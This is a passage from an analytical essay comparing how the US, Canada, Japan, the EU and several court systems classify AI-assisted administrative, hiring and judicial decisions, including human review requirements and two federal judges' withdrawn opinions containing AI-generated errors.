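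Officials are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which is harder to defend. A team that does not yet know how its system performs for disabled clients therefore gets a better result than a team that looked and found a problem. The second assessment, before launch, should correct some of this if the missing information has been found by then.

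The directive also deals briefly with dependence. Its 2023 text requires recovery strategies and continuity plans at the higher levels, in case the system becomes unavailable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to remove that clause from the directive's main requirements. A score for harm to clients is a poor way to decide who needs a continuity plan, because staff may be unable to work without a system that poses no harm to clients.

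### The Japanese official

Japan relies more on a designated official's judgment. DS-920, its guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, dates from May 2025 and was updated in 2026. Each ministry has a chief AI officer who oversees its uses of generative AI and is responsible for identifying the risky ones. A board of experts, with the Digital Agency as its secretariat, advises on cases that look high-risk.

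The 2025 version gives officials a worksheet with four considerations: who will use the system, what kind of work it supports, whether the model will learn from confidential or personal information, and whether an official will judge the output before anyone acts on it. The worksheet doesn't produce a score. The ministry uses it to structure its own judgment, and the board advises.

Letting a chief AI officer judge risk case by case suits a technology that changes faster than lists of high-risk uses. The officer can treat an unfamiliar use as high-risk as soon as it appears, without waiting for anyone to amend a memorandum or rewrite a questionnaire. However, two ministries may reach different conclusions about the same tool, and outsiders have less information for working out why. The advisory board can reduce these differences only in cases that a ministry brings to it, and an officer who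 underestimates a risk has no reason to do so.

Japan differs most clearly from the other two countries on the fourth consideration. In DS-920, having an official judge the output before it is used counts towards a lower risk. OMB says that a high-impact use remains high-impact even with human oversight, and Canada's directive covers systems that only advise an officer. Japan's approach is convincing if officials actually judge the output, but much less so if they mostly just agree with it.

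### Grading the grant file

The village association's application shows how much these methods can differ. The table treats the fund as if each country's government ran it, and assumes that an officer stays in charge until step 5. The Japanese column shows which way a chief AI officer would probably decide.

| Step | United States | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise the file | High-impact only if the decision mainly rests on the summary | Covered | Lower risk, as an officer judges it |
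| 2. Check completeness | Possibly high-impact, if a failed check blocks the application | Not covered, if it only finds empty fields | Lower risk, if staff confirm the result |
| 3. Draft a letter | Not high-impact while the outcome is blank | Not covered | Lower risk |
| 4. Recommend an outcome | High-impact if the officer relies on it | Covered | Depends on how the officer uses it |
| 5. Decide | High-impact if the effect is significant | Covered; the level decides whether a person must | Likely high-risk |
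| 6. Send and record | Not high-impact if it only carries out a person's decision | Not covered, if it takes no judgment | Higher risk if no one checks first |

The most instructive disagreement is over completeness checks. The Government of Canada lists checking that all mandatory fields are filled in as a clerical task outside its directive. In the American memorandum, the presumption for critical benefits extends to a person's "ability to apply for" them. A check that rejects the association because its second year of accounts has an unusual title would end the application before anyone had considered the roof. Canada would answer that deciding whether to accept an oddly titled document takes judgment, so the directive covers that check. The two policies may therefore agree about this hard case, though they start from opposite assumptions about a simple check for empty fields.

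Canada's rules, by contrast, clearly cover the summary because it helps an officer determine eligibility. In the United States, whether the summariser counts as high-impact depends on how much weight officers give its summaries. An American agency could keep using it outside that category as long as its officers actually read the originals.

Repairing a village hall could count as "critical" under the American definition, which includes an organisation's access to "other programs". Losing the hall would be a material effect by most people's standards. The repair probably falls outside the American list, which gives loans and public housing as examples, but the list is only a presumption. An American official who relied on the list alone would probably grade this decision too low.

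In Canada the association's file would probably be rated Level I or II. A system that scored half the points in every area would get 50%, the top of Level II, and a small grant for a building is unlikely to score higher. The directive would therefore let a model approve or refuse the grant without human involvement. The American high-impact category is no stricter on this point, since it requires "suitable" oversight but does not require a person to make each decision. In either country, other laws may well require an official to make the decision.

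The methods disagree mostly because they assess different units. OMB grades a use by its effect on whoever is subject to it. Canada grades a whole system, including its data and design, so the six steps would share one level if a single system performed them. Japan's officials also consider what happens between the output and the action. If a department combined six separate tools into one agent, its Canadian assessment would change at once, because a change in a system's functions requires a review, even though the effect on the village would be the same.

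### Small effects, many times over

One objection to all three methods is that they identify serious cases but miss a small task that a model performs forty thousand times. This applies especially to lists by field, which direct attention to policing, medicine and benefits but not to a tool that summarises letters for a grants office.

Suppose the fund receives 20,000 applications a year, and the summariser leaves out a letter of support in one file out of 200, or 100 files in all. If the missing letter would have changed the result in a tenth of those, ten associations lose their grants, though each omission looks minor on its own. Human officers also overlook letters, perhaps more of them, but forty officers overlook different ones. A model may miss the same kind of letter every time, such as handwritten ones. The losses would then fall on the villages where the letter writers are oldest,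 and an average error rate would not show this.

A defender of the rules can reply that none of them really sorts tasks by field. OMB calls its list non-exhaustive and tells agencies to base the final classification on the definition. Its description of AI risk includes cases where the model only informs a decision, performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action", and the last of these fits a dropped letter. Canada's directive covers the summariser even if it looks modest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles high volumes or affects many clients.

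The reply works for errors that add up across similar decisions, as long as someone looks at them together. Canada's 2024 proposals would help, because they require departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and to use these records to find problems. Thirty complaints about handwritten letters would show a pattern that one complaint about a missing letter would not. M-25-21 also requires monitoring for harm, but only for high-impact uses, and the summariser may never be classed as one. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use to OMB individually, but small uses do not get the same attention.

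The seriousness of a task's effects is harder to judge when they are small and never lead to a decision about a particular person. When a model sorts public comments, as one did for Japan's land and transport ministry, the person who wrote a misplaced comment does not lose a benefit or licence. But if the model consistently files tenants' objections under "other", the resulting policy may be different for every tenant in the country. Canada's directive does not cover this, because a general policy is not an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada only suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions. The American definition is broader, since it includes "actions" and public safety, but three of its six interests still belong to a particular person or organisation.

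An institution could include volume in the grade by multiplying the number of cases by the likely error rate and the harm from each error, then treating a large total like a single grave decision. That would cover the summariser. But it would require an error rate, which offices seldom have for a task they consider trivial, and it could make one person's catastrophe look equal to many minor nuisances. A more modest solution is to examine error patterns once volume passes a threshold, which leaves the protection for grave individual cases unchanged.

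An institution can't apply a threshold to a use that nobody has counted. The Canadian questionnaire is for a system with a responsible official, and an American inventory lists uses that an agency knows about. Forty grants officers who each paste files into the same approved chat tool, with their own prompts, may produce as many summaries as the official summariser would, but this use can go uncounted because each officer would describe it as a bit of help with the reading.

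## When a model's output becomes the basis of a decision

An officer may be right to describe the model as a bit of help with the reading, depending on what else the officer reads. If the officer refuses an association's grant application after reading only the model's summary, the summary has in effect determined the outcome, even though it contains no recommendation and a person signed the letter.

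A model can influence a decision without producing anything that looks like one. A summary determines which facts the officer knows, and a ranking determines which files the officer opens first. With 400 applicants for one post, the ranking also determines which files nobody opens. If the output is a recommendation, the officer can agree with one click but has to find a reason to disagree and write it down. The officer may not notice the effect. OMB's list of AI risks includes cases where decision-makers do not know how far the AI influenced their decision.

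The American high-impact category depends on whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision, but M-25-21 does not define that phrase. A footnote adds only that AI used in a high-impact field falls outside the category if its output does not actually serve as such a basis. Agencies therefore have to decide when help with a decision becomes a principal basis for it.

### The argument from justification

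The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, proposed an answer in the memorandum that Kupor issued on 27 August 2026 to encourage agencies to use more AI. According to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, agencies had been "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard, and hiring takes 87 days on average. The government's target is 80 days.

OPM's argument concerns what justifies a decision. Suppose an official rejects an applicant because a model reported that she lacks the required year of experience, and the official has checked nothing else. The model's output is a principal basis for the rejection because it is the only justification. If the official instead reads her application, compares it with the requirement and reaches the same conclusion, the application and the official's own judgment justify the rejection. The decision would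 then be just as well supported without the model's output.

A model's output can be a principal basis for a decision even when a person formally approves the result, because a signature adds no fact or reason to the file. OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category, and calls the inquiry "functional, not formal".

OPM's argument is persuasive, but it depends on a reading of M-25-21 that a stricter official could dispute. OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision could have more than one. An official who reads the model's conclusion before the application may rely on both. OPM assumes that a proper review replaces the output as the justification, but the review might only add a second one.

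M-25-21 takes precedence over OPM's views. OPM consulted OMB in developing these views, but they are not official OMB determinations, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

### Five hiring tasks

Kupor applies the argument to common uses of AI in hiring, five of which are covered in the table. The "scoring plan" is what federal recruiters call a crediting plan, the agency's key for awarding points to applicants.

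| Task | Generally not high-impact if | What changes the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a job notice | The responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | High-impact if the official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Summarise a résumé against the criteria | The official evaluates the whole application and decides on that basis | High-impact if officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the application |
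| Recommend rejection | The official checks the reasons against the application and records an independent conclusion | High-impact if the official's recorded reasons merely restate the model's |
| Score candidates | An official reviews the application and can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | High-impact if nobody can trace or review how the score arose, even if an official certifies it |
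| Analyse completed hiring in aggregate | The results describe patterns, and no decision about an individual depends on them | Needs a new assessment if someone uses the results for a decision about an identifiable person |

A job notice can be high-impact even though it rejects nobody, because a requirement for five years' experience with one software package, for example, excludes people before they apply. OPM is even stricter about drafts of qualification requirements, interview questions and scoring plans, because agencies later use them to judge applicants. Federal regulations require agencies to validate such material against the duties of the job. If an agency has not done this and documented it before using a model's draft, OPM treats the use as high-impact.

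Summarising résumés for screening, recommending rejection and scoring all fall under M-25-21's presumption of high impact. For a summary, OPM expects the model to identify the documents behind each finding and the agency to check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant. The official must also be someone who "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves". If the model is usually right, an official who never opened the application would usually meet this last condition, so the test is meaningful only because the official must actually review the application.

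The conditions for scoring require the official to evaluate the whole application but allow them to review how a score arose "in summary form". A line such as "15 points: three years as a budget analyst, résumé page 2" lets the official check the points against the plan, but it doesn't show that the model overlooked a relevant job on page 4.

Aggregate analysis is the easiest case until an agency uses the results to make a decision about a particular person. For example, a study of 2,000 completed hires might show that one manager rarely selects older applicants, and the agency might then use the study to discipline that manager. If the study suggests that a particular applicant lost a job through an error, OPM wants the agency to use its existing correction procedures instead of acting directly on the model's output.

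OPM also considers a tool that checks a hiring file for missing papers before the final offer. An official must verify any flag that could remove a candidate, and cannot treat the absence of a flag as a substitute for their own certification. This precaution is sensible because an office that stops checking unflagged files is letting the model decide whether they are complete.

### SCHUFA and the score that decided

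European judges considered a similar question in a case about a loan. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, and said that its customers made the decisions.

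Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. If SCHUFA only prepared a decision that a bank then made, the article would not apply to the company.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. The calculation was automated, and it affected people significantly because the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score is therefore already a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

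Under the ruling, the relevant decision occurred when SCHUFA's computers produced the score, even if a bank employee handled the application before the bank sent its letter. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know that logic. A ministry that buys scores from a contractor could create the same gap. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one ministry both runs the model and makes the decision, since the CJEU tied its argument about circumvention to an arrangement with three parties, and a ministry can at least be asked to explain its own system.

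OPM looks for the justification in an individual file, while the European judges relied on a pattern across many files. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A pattern is harder to fake with good paperwork, but the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong".

### The AI Act's exceptions for minor tasks

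The EU's AI Act classifies systems by what their providers intend them to do. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which include recruitment and essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
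- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it opened to consultation in May, interpret these conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by grade level counts as a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it involves a judgment that may shape the assessment. Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim can be preparatory, but recommending an outcome for the claim can't.

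The draft and OPM's memorandum differ on résumés. Under the draft, software that converts résumés into a searchable database can be exempt. Software that assesses how well a candidate's experience fits the selection criteria is high-risk, because an evaluation only has to be one that "appreciably influences the decision-making process". In one example, the European Commission classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even though its users can review and override the results, because recruiters use its scores as a primary input.

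An American agency can therefore take a résumé matcher out of the high-impact category by making sure that officials actually read the applications. But telling customers to read them doesn't take a European provider's product out of the high-risk category, because adding a reviewer doesn't change what the product is for. Human involvement may still help to show that the product's task is only procedural or preparatory.

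This difference arises because the provider classifies the system before selling it or putting it into service, and cannot know whether a particular office will review the results carefully. The European method is harder to evade by promising a review, but it also imposes duties where the review is excellent. Another advantage is that the European Commission would assess an AI agent's linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, so a provider could not get the agent exempted by dividing it into small, harmless-looking tasks.

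None of these duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

The village association would get little protection from either European test. Article 22 protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, and the AI Act's entry on public benefits concerns the eligibility of a "natural person", meaning a human being. Neither description fits an association with its own legal personality. If the same fund paid hardship grants to families, both tests could apply to the same software. The American test covers organisations as well as individuals.

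### Pintarich and the letter nobody had decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered what happens when a computer produces a decision letter but no official has made the decision. An official had produced the letter by typing some details into a template for bulk letters, without a language model.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. On 8 December 2014, after some telephone calls, the office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid the full amount on time.

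The official responsible, Mr Celantano, had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest separately, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. The office later described the letter as an error and, in 2016, cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in 2014 and could not decide it again.

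Pintarich lost by two judges to one. The majority agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one. But they held that an official could cancel the interest only by mentally reaching a conclusion and expressing it through some outward act. Nobody had reached the conclusion that the letter expressed. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a case "unlikely to arise very often".

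Justice Kerr dissented and doubted that prediction. He thought the usual expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He reasoned that an official who signs a dictated letter without noticing a typist's mistake has still made a decision, and he saw no difference here. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

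The majority's reasoning could harm people who rely on letters from AI agents. Suppose an agent sends the village association a letter approving its grant, although no officer has considered the application, and the association signs a contract with a roofer. The department might then argue that it never made a decision and owes nothing under the letter. If that argument succeeded, the association would have to pay the roofer itself because no human had considered its application, whereas OPM's test adds safeguards when human thought is absent. The argument would not always succeed, because the majority treated its formula as a general statement that may not fit every issue, and some Australian statutes explicitly let a computer program make decisions for an agency.

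Routine approval is harder to classify. An officer who clicks "approve" on an unread recommendation has presumably reached some conclusion, even if only that the model is probably right. *Pintarich* does not settle whether that is enough, because Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest at all. If it is enough, the approval will be a legally valid decision, even though OPM finds that the model supplied the justification in this situation.

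### Two offices with identical files

Suppose two federal offices use the same model to screen 300 applicants for a post. In each office, the model marks 120 applicants as unqualified and, for each, gives a reason and cites a page of the application. A personnel specialist either changes the result or clicks "agree", and signs a statement that they reviewed the application.

The specialist in the first office reads all 120 applications and overturns three results. The specialist in the second office reads only the model's reasons, which sound plausible, and overturns two results because those applicants happened to call. The finished files from both offices would look much the same to an inspector, each with a recommendation, a reason, a page reference and a signature.

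Under OPM's test, the use is high-impact in the second office but not in the first. The European Commission's draft would make the system high-risk in both. The SCHUFA ruling is less conclusive. Both offices follow the model in more than 97% of the cases it marks as unqualified, which looks like strong reliance. But in the first office the rate may be high simply because the model is good at the task and a careful reader usually reaches the same answer independently.

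Other records can separate the two offices, though some are much better evidence than others.

Access logs are most useful for proving that no review occurred. If nobody opened 115 of the 120 applications, the model's output was the basis for those rejections, regardless of what the specialist signed. If someone opened all 120, the logs prove less, since a person can open a document without reading it. Timing helps a little, because a specialist who signed 120 rejections in an hour spent an average of 30 seconds on each, which is not enough to read a federal résumé and its attachments.

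The written reasons can be evidence that the specialist reviewed the application. OPM treats reasons that merely repeat the model's as a sign that the model supplied the justification. That is a reasonable warning sign, but a careful specialist may also leave a correct sentence unchanged, and a careless one can ask another model to rephrase it. Reasons that mention a detail from the application that isn't in the model's output, such as a part-time job the specialist considered and found too short, are stronger evidence, because the specialist could hardly have known about it without looking at the application.

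An office could also hide the model's recommendation in a small sample of cases, such as one file in twenty, or six of the 120, until the specialist has recorded a conclusion. This would directly test OPM's condition that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, and would show how often the specialist and the model disagree when neither has influenced the other. Experiments have examined the separate question of whether reviewers notice a wrong recommendation that is already on the screen.

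OPM requires part of this evidence. The file must contain the specialist's independent conclusion, the model must cite its sources, and the agency must check accuracy by sampling. OPM does not require logs of what officials opened. Its sample waiver text mentions audit logs as a possible safeguard, but waivers are for uses the agency has already acknowledged are high-impact. Logs would be at least as useful for uses the agency says are not high-impact.

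### Review that exists only on paper

The obvious objection to OPM's test is that an agency can avoid the high-impact safeguards by describing a review that hardly happens. Kupor provides a form on which the agency describes its "independent review, evaluation, and adoption steps". Once an official fills it in and sends it to the chief AI officer, a résumé screener no longer counts as high-impact, and the agency no longer has to follow the minimum practices for it.

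Under the memorandum, if officials in practice approve outputs without looking at the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact despite the "nominal review step". A false description of the review therefore does not change the correct classification. The agency also commits on the form to revisit its determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. OPM's test gives agencies a good incentive, because they can legitimately avoid the extra requirements by having someone read the applications. That may well help an applicant with an unusual career more than another impact assessment would.

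This answers the objection by definition, but it is much less effective for enforcement. Whether the use is high-impact depends on how officials behave after the system is running, and an agency that starts with the wrong classification escapes the monitoring most likely to expose the mistake. OPM partly fills this gap by requiring agencies to keep every hiring action auditable. But it offers the form as an optional convenience, and it does not intend the memorandum to be more restrictive than M-25-21. An agency that ignored one of its conditions could argue that it had departed from OPM's opinion without breaking a rule.

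Outside checks are limited too. OMB can ask to see an agency's determinations, and OPM plans to cover AI in its oversight of the hiring it delegates to agencies. The EU's AI Act goes further. It also lets providers classify their own systems, but they must document any exemption and register the system in a public database. National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, can examine the classification and penalise a provider that chose it to avoid the rules.

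Specialists will also face pressure to review less because the tool is meant to save time. OPM wants faster hiring, and a specialist who reads every application in full saves little time. Page references reduce this conflict by letting specialists quickly confirm what the model found. They do not help specialists find what it missed, and omissions are the errors most likely to hurt a qualified applicant whom the model has marked for rejection.

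An agency could address much of this by collecting evidence before it claims that a use is not high-impact. OPM accepts that only a "documented factual basis" can overcome the presumption, and a plan for a workflow that nobody has yet used provides few facts. Under M-25-21's exemption for pilots, the agency could run a trial for a few months and base its determination on the logs, written reasons and sample of blind reviews it produces. It would need to collect this evidence again later, since specialists who know they are in a trial will probably read more carefully than they do a year afterwards.

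## Functions reserved for people in courts and government

An agency can satisfy OPM's test by having officials read the applications and keeping evidence that they did. No such evidence would be enough for reserved functions, which are tasks that the rules keep for people however well a model performs them. Judging is the clearest example. In September 2026, Quebec's courts, from the Court of Appeal down to the municipal courts, adopted common guidelines that let judges use generative AI for certain supporting tasks. Under the guidelines, it cannot replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*).

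Some functions are reserved for people because current AI tools make mistakes. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does not recommend AI for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This objection applies to the products available in autumn 2025, and a better product would remove it. Reserving a function for people permanently requires a reason that would still hold if the model never made mistakes.

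### Grounds other than error

Legal authority is the clearest of these grounds. A judge's power to decide comes from an appointment under the law, and the judge can't pass it on. The law firm BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) describes a ruling of 22 April 2026 about an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose award binds the parties. Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside because nonexistent legal references were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. According to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, Sheehan also held that the arbitrator could not delegate his authority to a third party, much less to a language model. By that reasoning, the delegation would be just as unlawful if every reference were genuine, though the parties would be far less likely to find out. Better models would not change this, but a legislature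 could allow such delegation, at least for lesser decisions. Some Australian statutes already let a computer program decide for an agency.

Judges must also be independent of the government and of anyone with an interest in the case. When a parliamentarian asked what safeguards covered AI in the English courts, Levitt (2025), in *Courts*, replied for the Ministry of Justice that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies. A supplier can change a model overnight, and either the supplier or the ministry that pays for the licence may be a party to a case the next month. Control over the model helps more than accuracy here, because the concern is who could alter it. Under the latest English rules, a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess new tools and uses before they can proceed.

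The duty to give reasons is a more mixed ground for reserving judgments for people. A court explains its judgment so that the losing party knows why it lost and a higher court can check the result. If reasons have no other purpose, a model that writes sound ones is enough, and the ground weakens as models improve. But people also expect the reasons to be the ones that moved the judge. If a judge decides for a tenant by instinct and then asks a model for three pages in support, those pages may be excellent law but still give a false account of why the tenant won.

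The parties' right to respond to what influenced the judge may well become more important as models improve. For example, a tenant's case might turn on when mould appeared, and the judge might ask a model how fast mould grows and get the answer that it takes weeks. That answer is correct in general, but because neither side raised the point, the landlord's lawyer never gets to show that this flat had a flood the day before. Judges are more likely to trust such an answer from a more accurate model, so it does more damage when a party could have responded with relevant evidence. Under the English guidance, judges do not generally need to describe their research or preparatory work. That custom is easier to defend for law, which lawyers can look up afterwards, than for facts about a flat.

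Of the reasons for reserving functions for people, lack of public acceptance is the most likely to weaken. In a survey of Canadian courts by the magazine Canadian Lawyer, the Federal Court indicated that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public. The court presumably thinks the public might agree, and a long record of accurate work would be a good reason to. Public acceptance could also collapse after a single scandal, regardless of the error rate.

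### What courts allow, task by task

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its courts on 31 July 2025. The judiciary declined to release the text, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, so outsiders know the contents mainly from an October 2025 letter to the Senate by Judge Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify all output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and it encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which its approved tools may be used.

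The table compares this rule with three others: the Washington, DC, courts' policy, described in *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026); the New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025); and the English guidance.

| Task | US federal courts | Washington, DC | New York | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents | Not mentioned in Conrad's letter | Support staff may use AI for document review | A valuable use; check against the original if colleagues will rely on it | Potentially useful, but judges must read the documents themselves |
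| Legal research | "Extreme caution" on novel questions | Allowed for support staff | General-purpose tools unsuitable; verify AI output from legal research platforms | Not recommended for finding new material; may jog the memory |
| Draft text | Verify everything | The user answers for accuracy | Memos, letters and speeches; no legal writing with general-purpose tools | Emails and memoranda |
| Decide a case | Advises against delegating it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden since 2026 in express terms |

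All four keep the decision for judges, and they disagree most about research. The English reason for limiting research is that AI is a poor way to find information the user cannot verify. Any lawyer can look up a citation in a maintained database, so this limit concerns how people use the tool and could be relaxed without changing the judge's role.

No permanent federal policy has followed. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters report from September, says that the judiciary's 24-member AI task force has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, with more expected within a year. Meanwhile, courts use AI for paperwork. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court where people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year, uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. Three appeals courts use it to check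 tens of thousands of filings for compliance with their rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit explained that the software flags defects but doesn't reject appeals, and the clerk's office tells the litigant to file again. This is kinder to litigants than a completeness check that ends an application.

In England, courts have begun testing AI on tasks closer to the evidence, while the wording that reserves decisions for judges has become stricter. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, promises a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decisions without replacing them. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or replacing judges' reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The article also reports pilots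 in building chronologies and analysing documents, neither of which was listed as a useful task in 2025. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice, predicted that lawyers and judges would use AI "in every aspect" of their work.

California reserves less for people, and its standard for judges lets them use AI "for adjudicative tasks" (Open Legal Blog Archive, *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*, 2025). The optional California Courts (2025) model policy, which courts could use to meet a deadline of 15 December 2025, does not cover such tasks. The state's final rule for courts requires disclosure only when AI output makes up the whole of a work for the public, whereas an earlier proposal by the California Courts required it when AI output made up a "substantial portion".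 A clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI-written leaflet can therefore leave off the label.

Five judges and a computer science professor wrote *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025) for the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute. Its guidelines hold that judicial authority belongs solely to judicial officers, but they also list uses of AI that go well beyond office work, such as drafting routine administrative orders, making timelines, and checking whether a party's brief misstates the law or omits a relevant legal authority.

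International bodies have mostly written principles. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals set out fifteen, including human oversight. But CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, sorted uses by task in its 2018 ethical charter, long before chatbots reached the courts. For example, it encouraged better searching of case law but had the "most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal matters.

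Brazil turned a similar list into binding rules. Resolution 615 of March 2025, by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, classifies systems by what they do. Weighing evidence and drawing conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including the amount of damages, are high-risk. Transcription, anonymisation and routine procedural steps are low-risk. Supporting text for a judgment is also low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. Courts may use high-risk systems under audit and monitoring, but the resolution prohibits systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions. In Washington, DC, by contrast, the guide for support staff lists risk assessments for reoffending among the permissible uses. American courts used statistical risk scores well before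 language models existed, which may explain why the item looks routine there.

### The errors in two federal courts

In summer 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions that contained invented material. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October, and they replied within about two weeks.

The New Jersey case, *CorMedix*, was a lawsuit by investors against a company. Judge Julien Neals's court entered an opinion on 30 June. On 22 July the defendants' lawyer pointed out that the opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that were not in the cited sources. The opinion also included quotations that did not appear in the earlier judgments it cited, and said that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed. Neals had the opinion removed the next day and issued a new one on 19 August.

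Judge Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, violating the policies of both his chambers and the law school. Drafts in his chambers were supposed to pass several levels of review, including a citation check, but someone put this early draft on the public record before any review. Neals has since strengthened the review process and put in writing his previously verbal ban on using generative AI to research or draft opinions. The ban doesn't cover ordinary research tools with built-in AI that users can't avoid. Even the chambers' citation checker contains AI, and clerks have to verify its work.

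In the Mississippi case, a teachers' union and others sued state officials, and on 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that stops someone from acting until the court can consider the matter properly. The order, as Grassley set out, named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the statute at issue, made factual claims that the record did not support, and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. The defendants objected on 22 July, and the court replaced the order with a corrected one the next day.

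According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case record, and an early draft went out without the usual review. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft before he receives it. Staff must also print all cited cases from a legal database and attach them to the final draft.

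Printouts of the cited cases would have done little to prevent the errors in the 20 July order. The errors Grassley listed concerned parties, witnesses, facts and a statute, not invented cases. The second clerk might have caught them, but only by reading the record. In New Jersey, the printouts would have exposed the false quotations from judgments, but not the statements falsely attributed to the defendants.

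The judges and Grassley disagreed about how serious this was. In August, Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain further. He later said he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in core legal reasoning. Grassley thought that citing absent witnesses was an error of substance. His argument is stronger, because a court grants an emergency order based on evidence, and four declarations that do not exist are a defect in that evidence. Grassley also complained that the new *CorMedix* opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote in the new opinion, which acknowledges that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but doesn't mention ChatGPT.

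Neither judge meant to delegate a decision. In their letters, both described a draft that was released by mistake, but neither said whether they had read it. The federal guidance against delegating core functions came out on 31 July, too late for either case. It probably would not have prevented them anyway, because an intern doing research and a clerk summarising a record could each have believed that the judge would still decide.

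### What federal judges say they do

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how common such uses are. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a five-minute survey to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 serving federal judges, keeping the proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 502, 112 (22.3%) replied.

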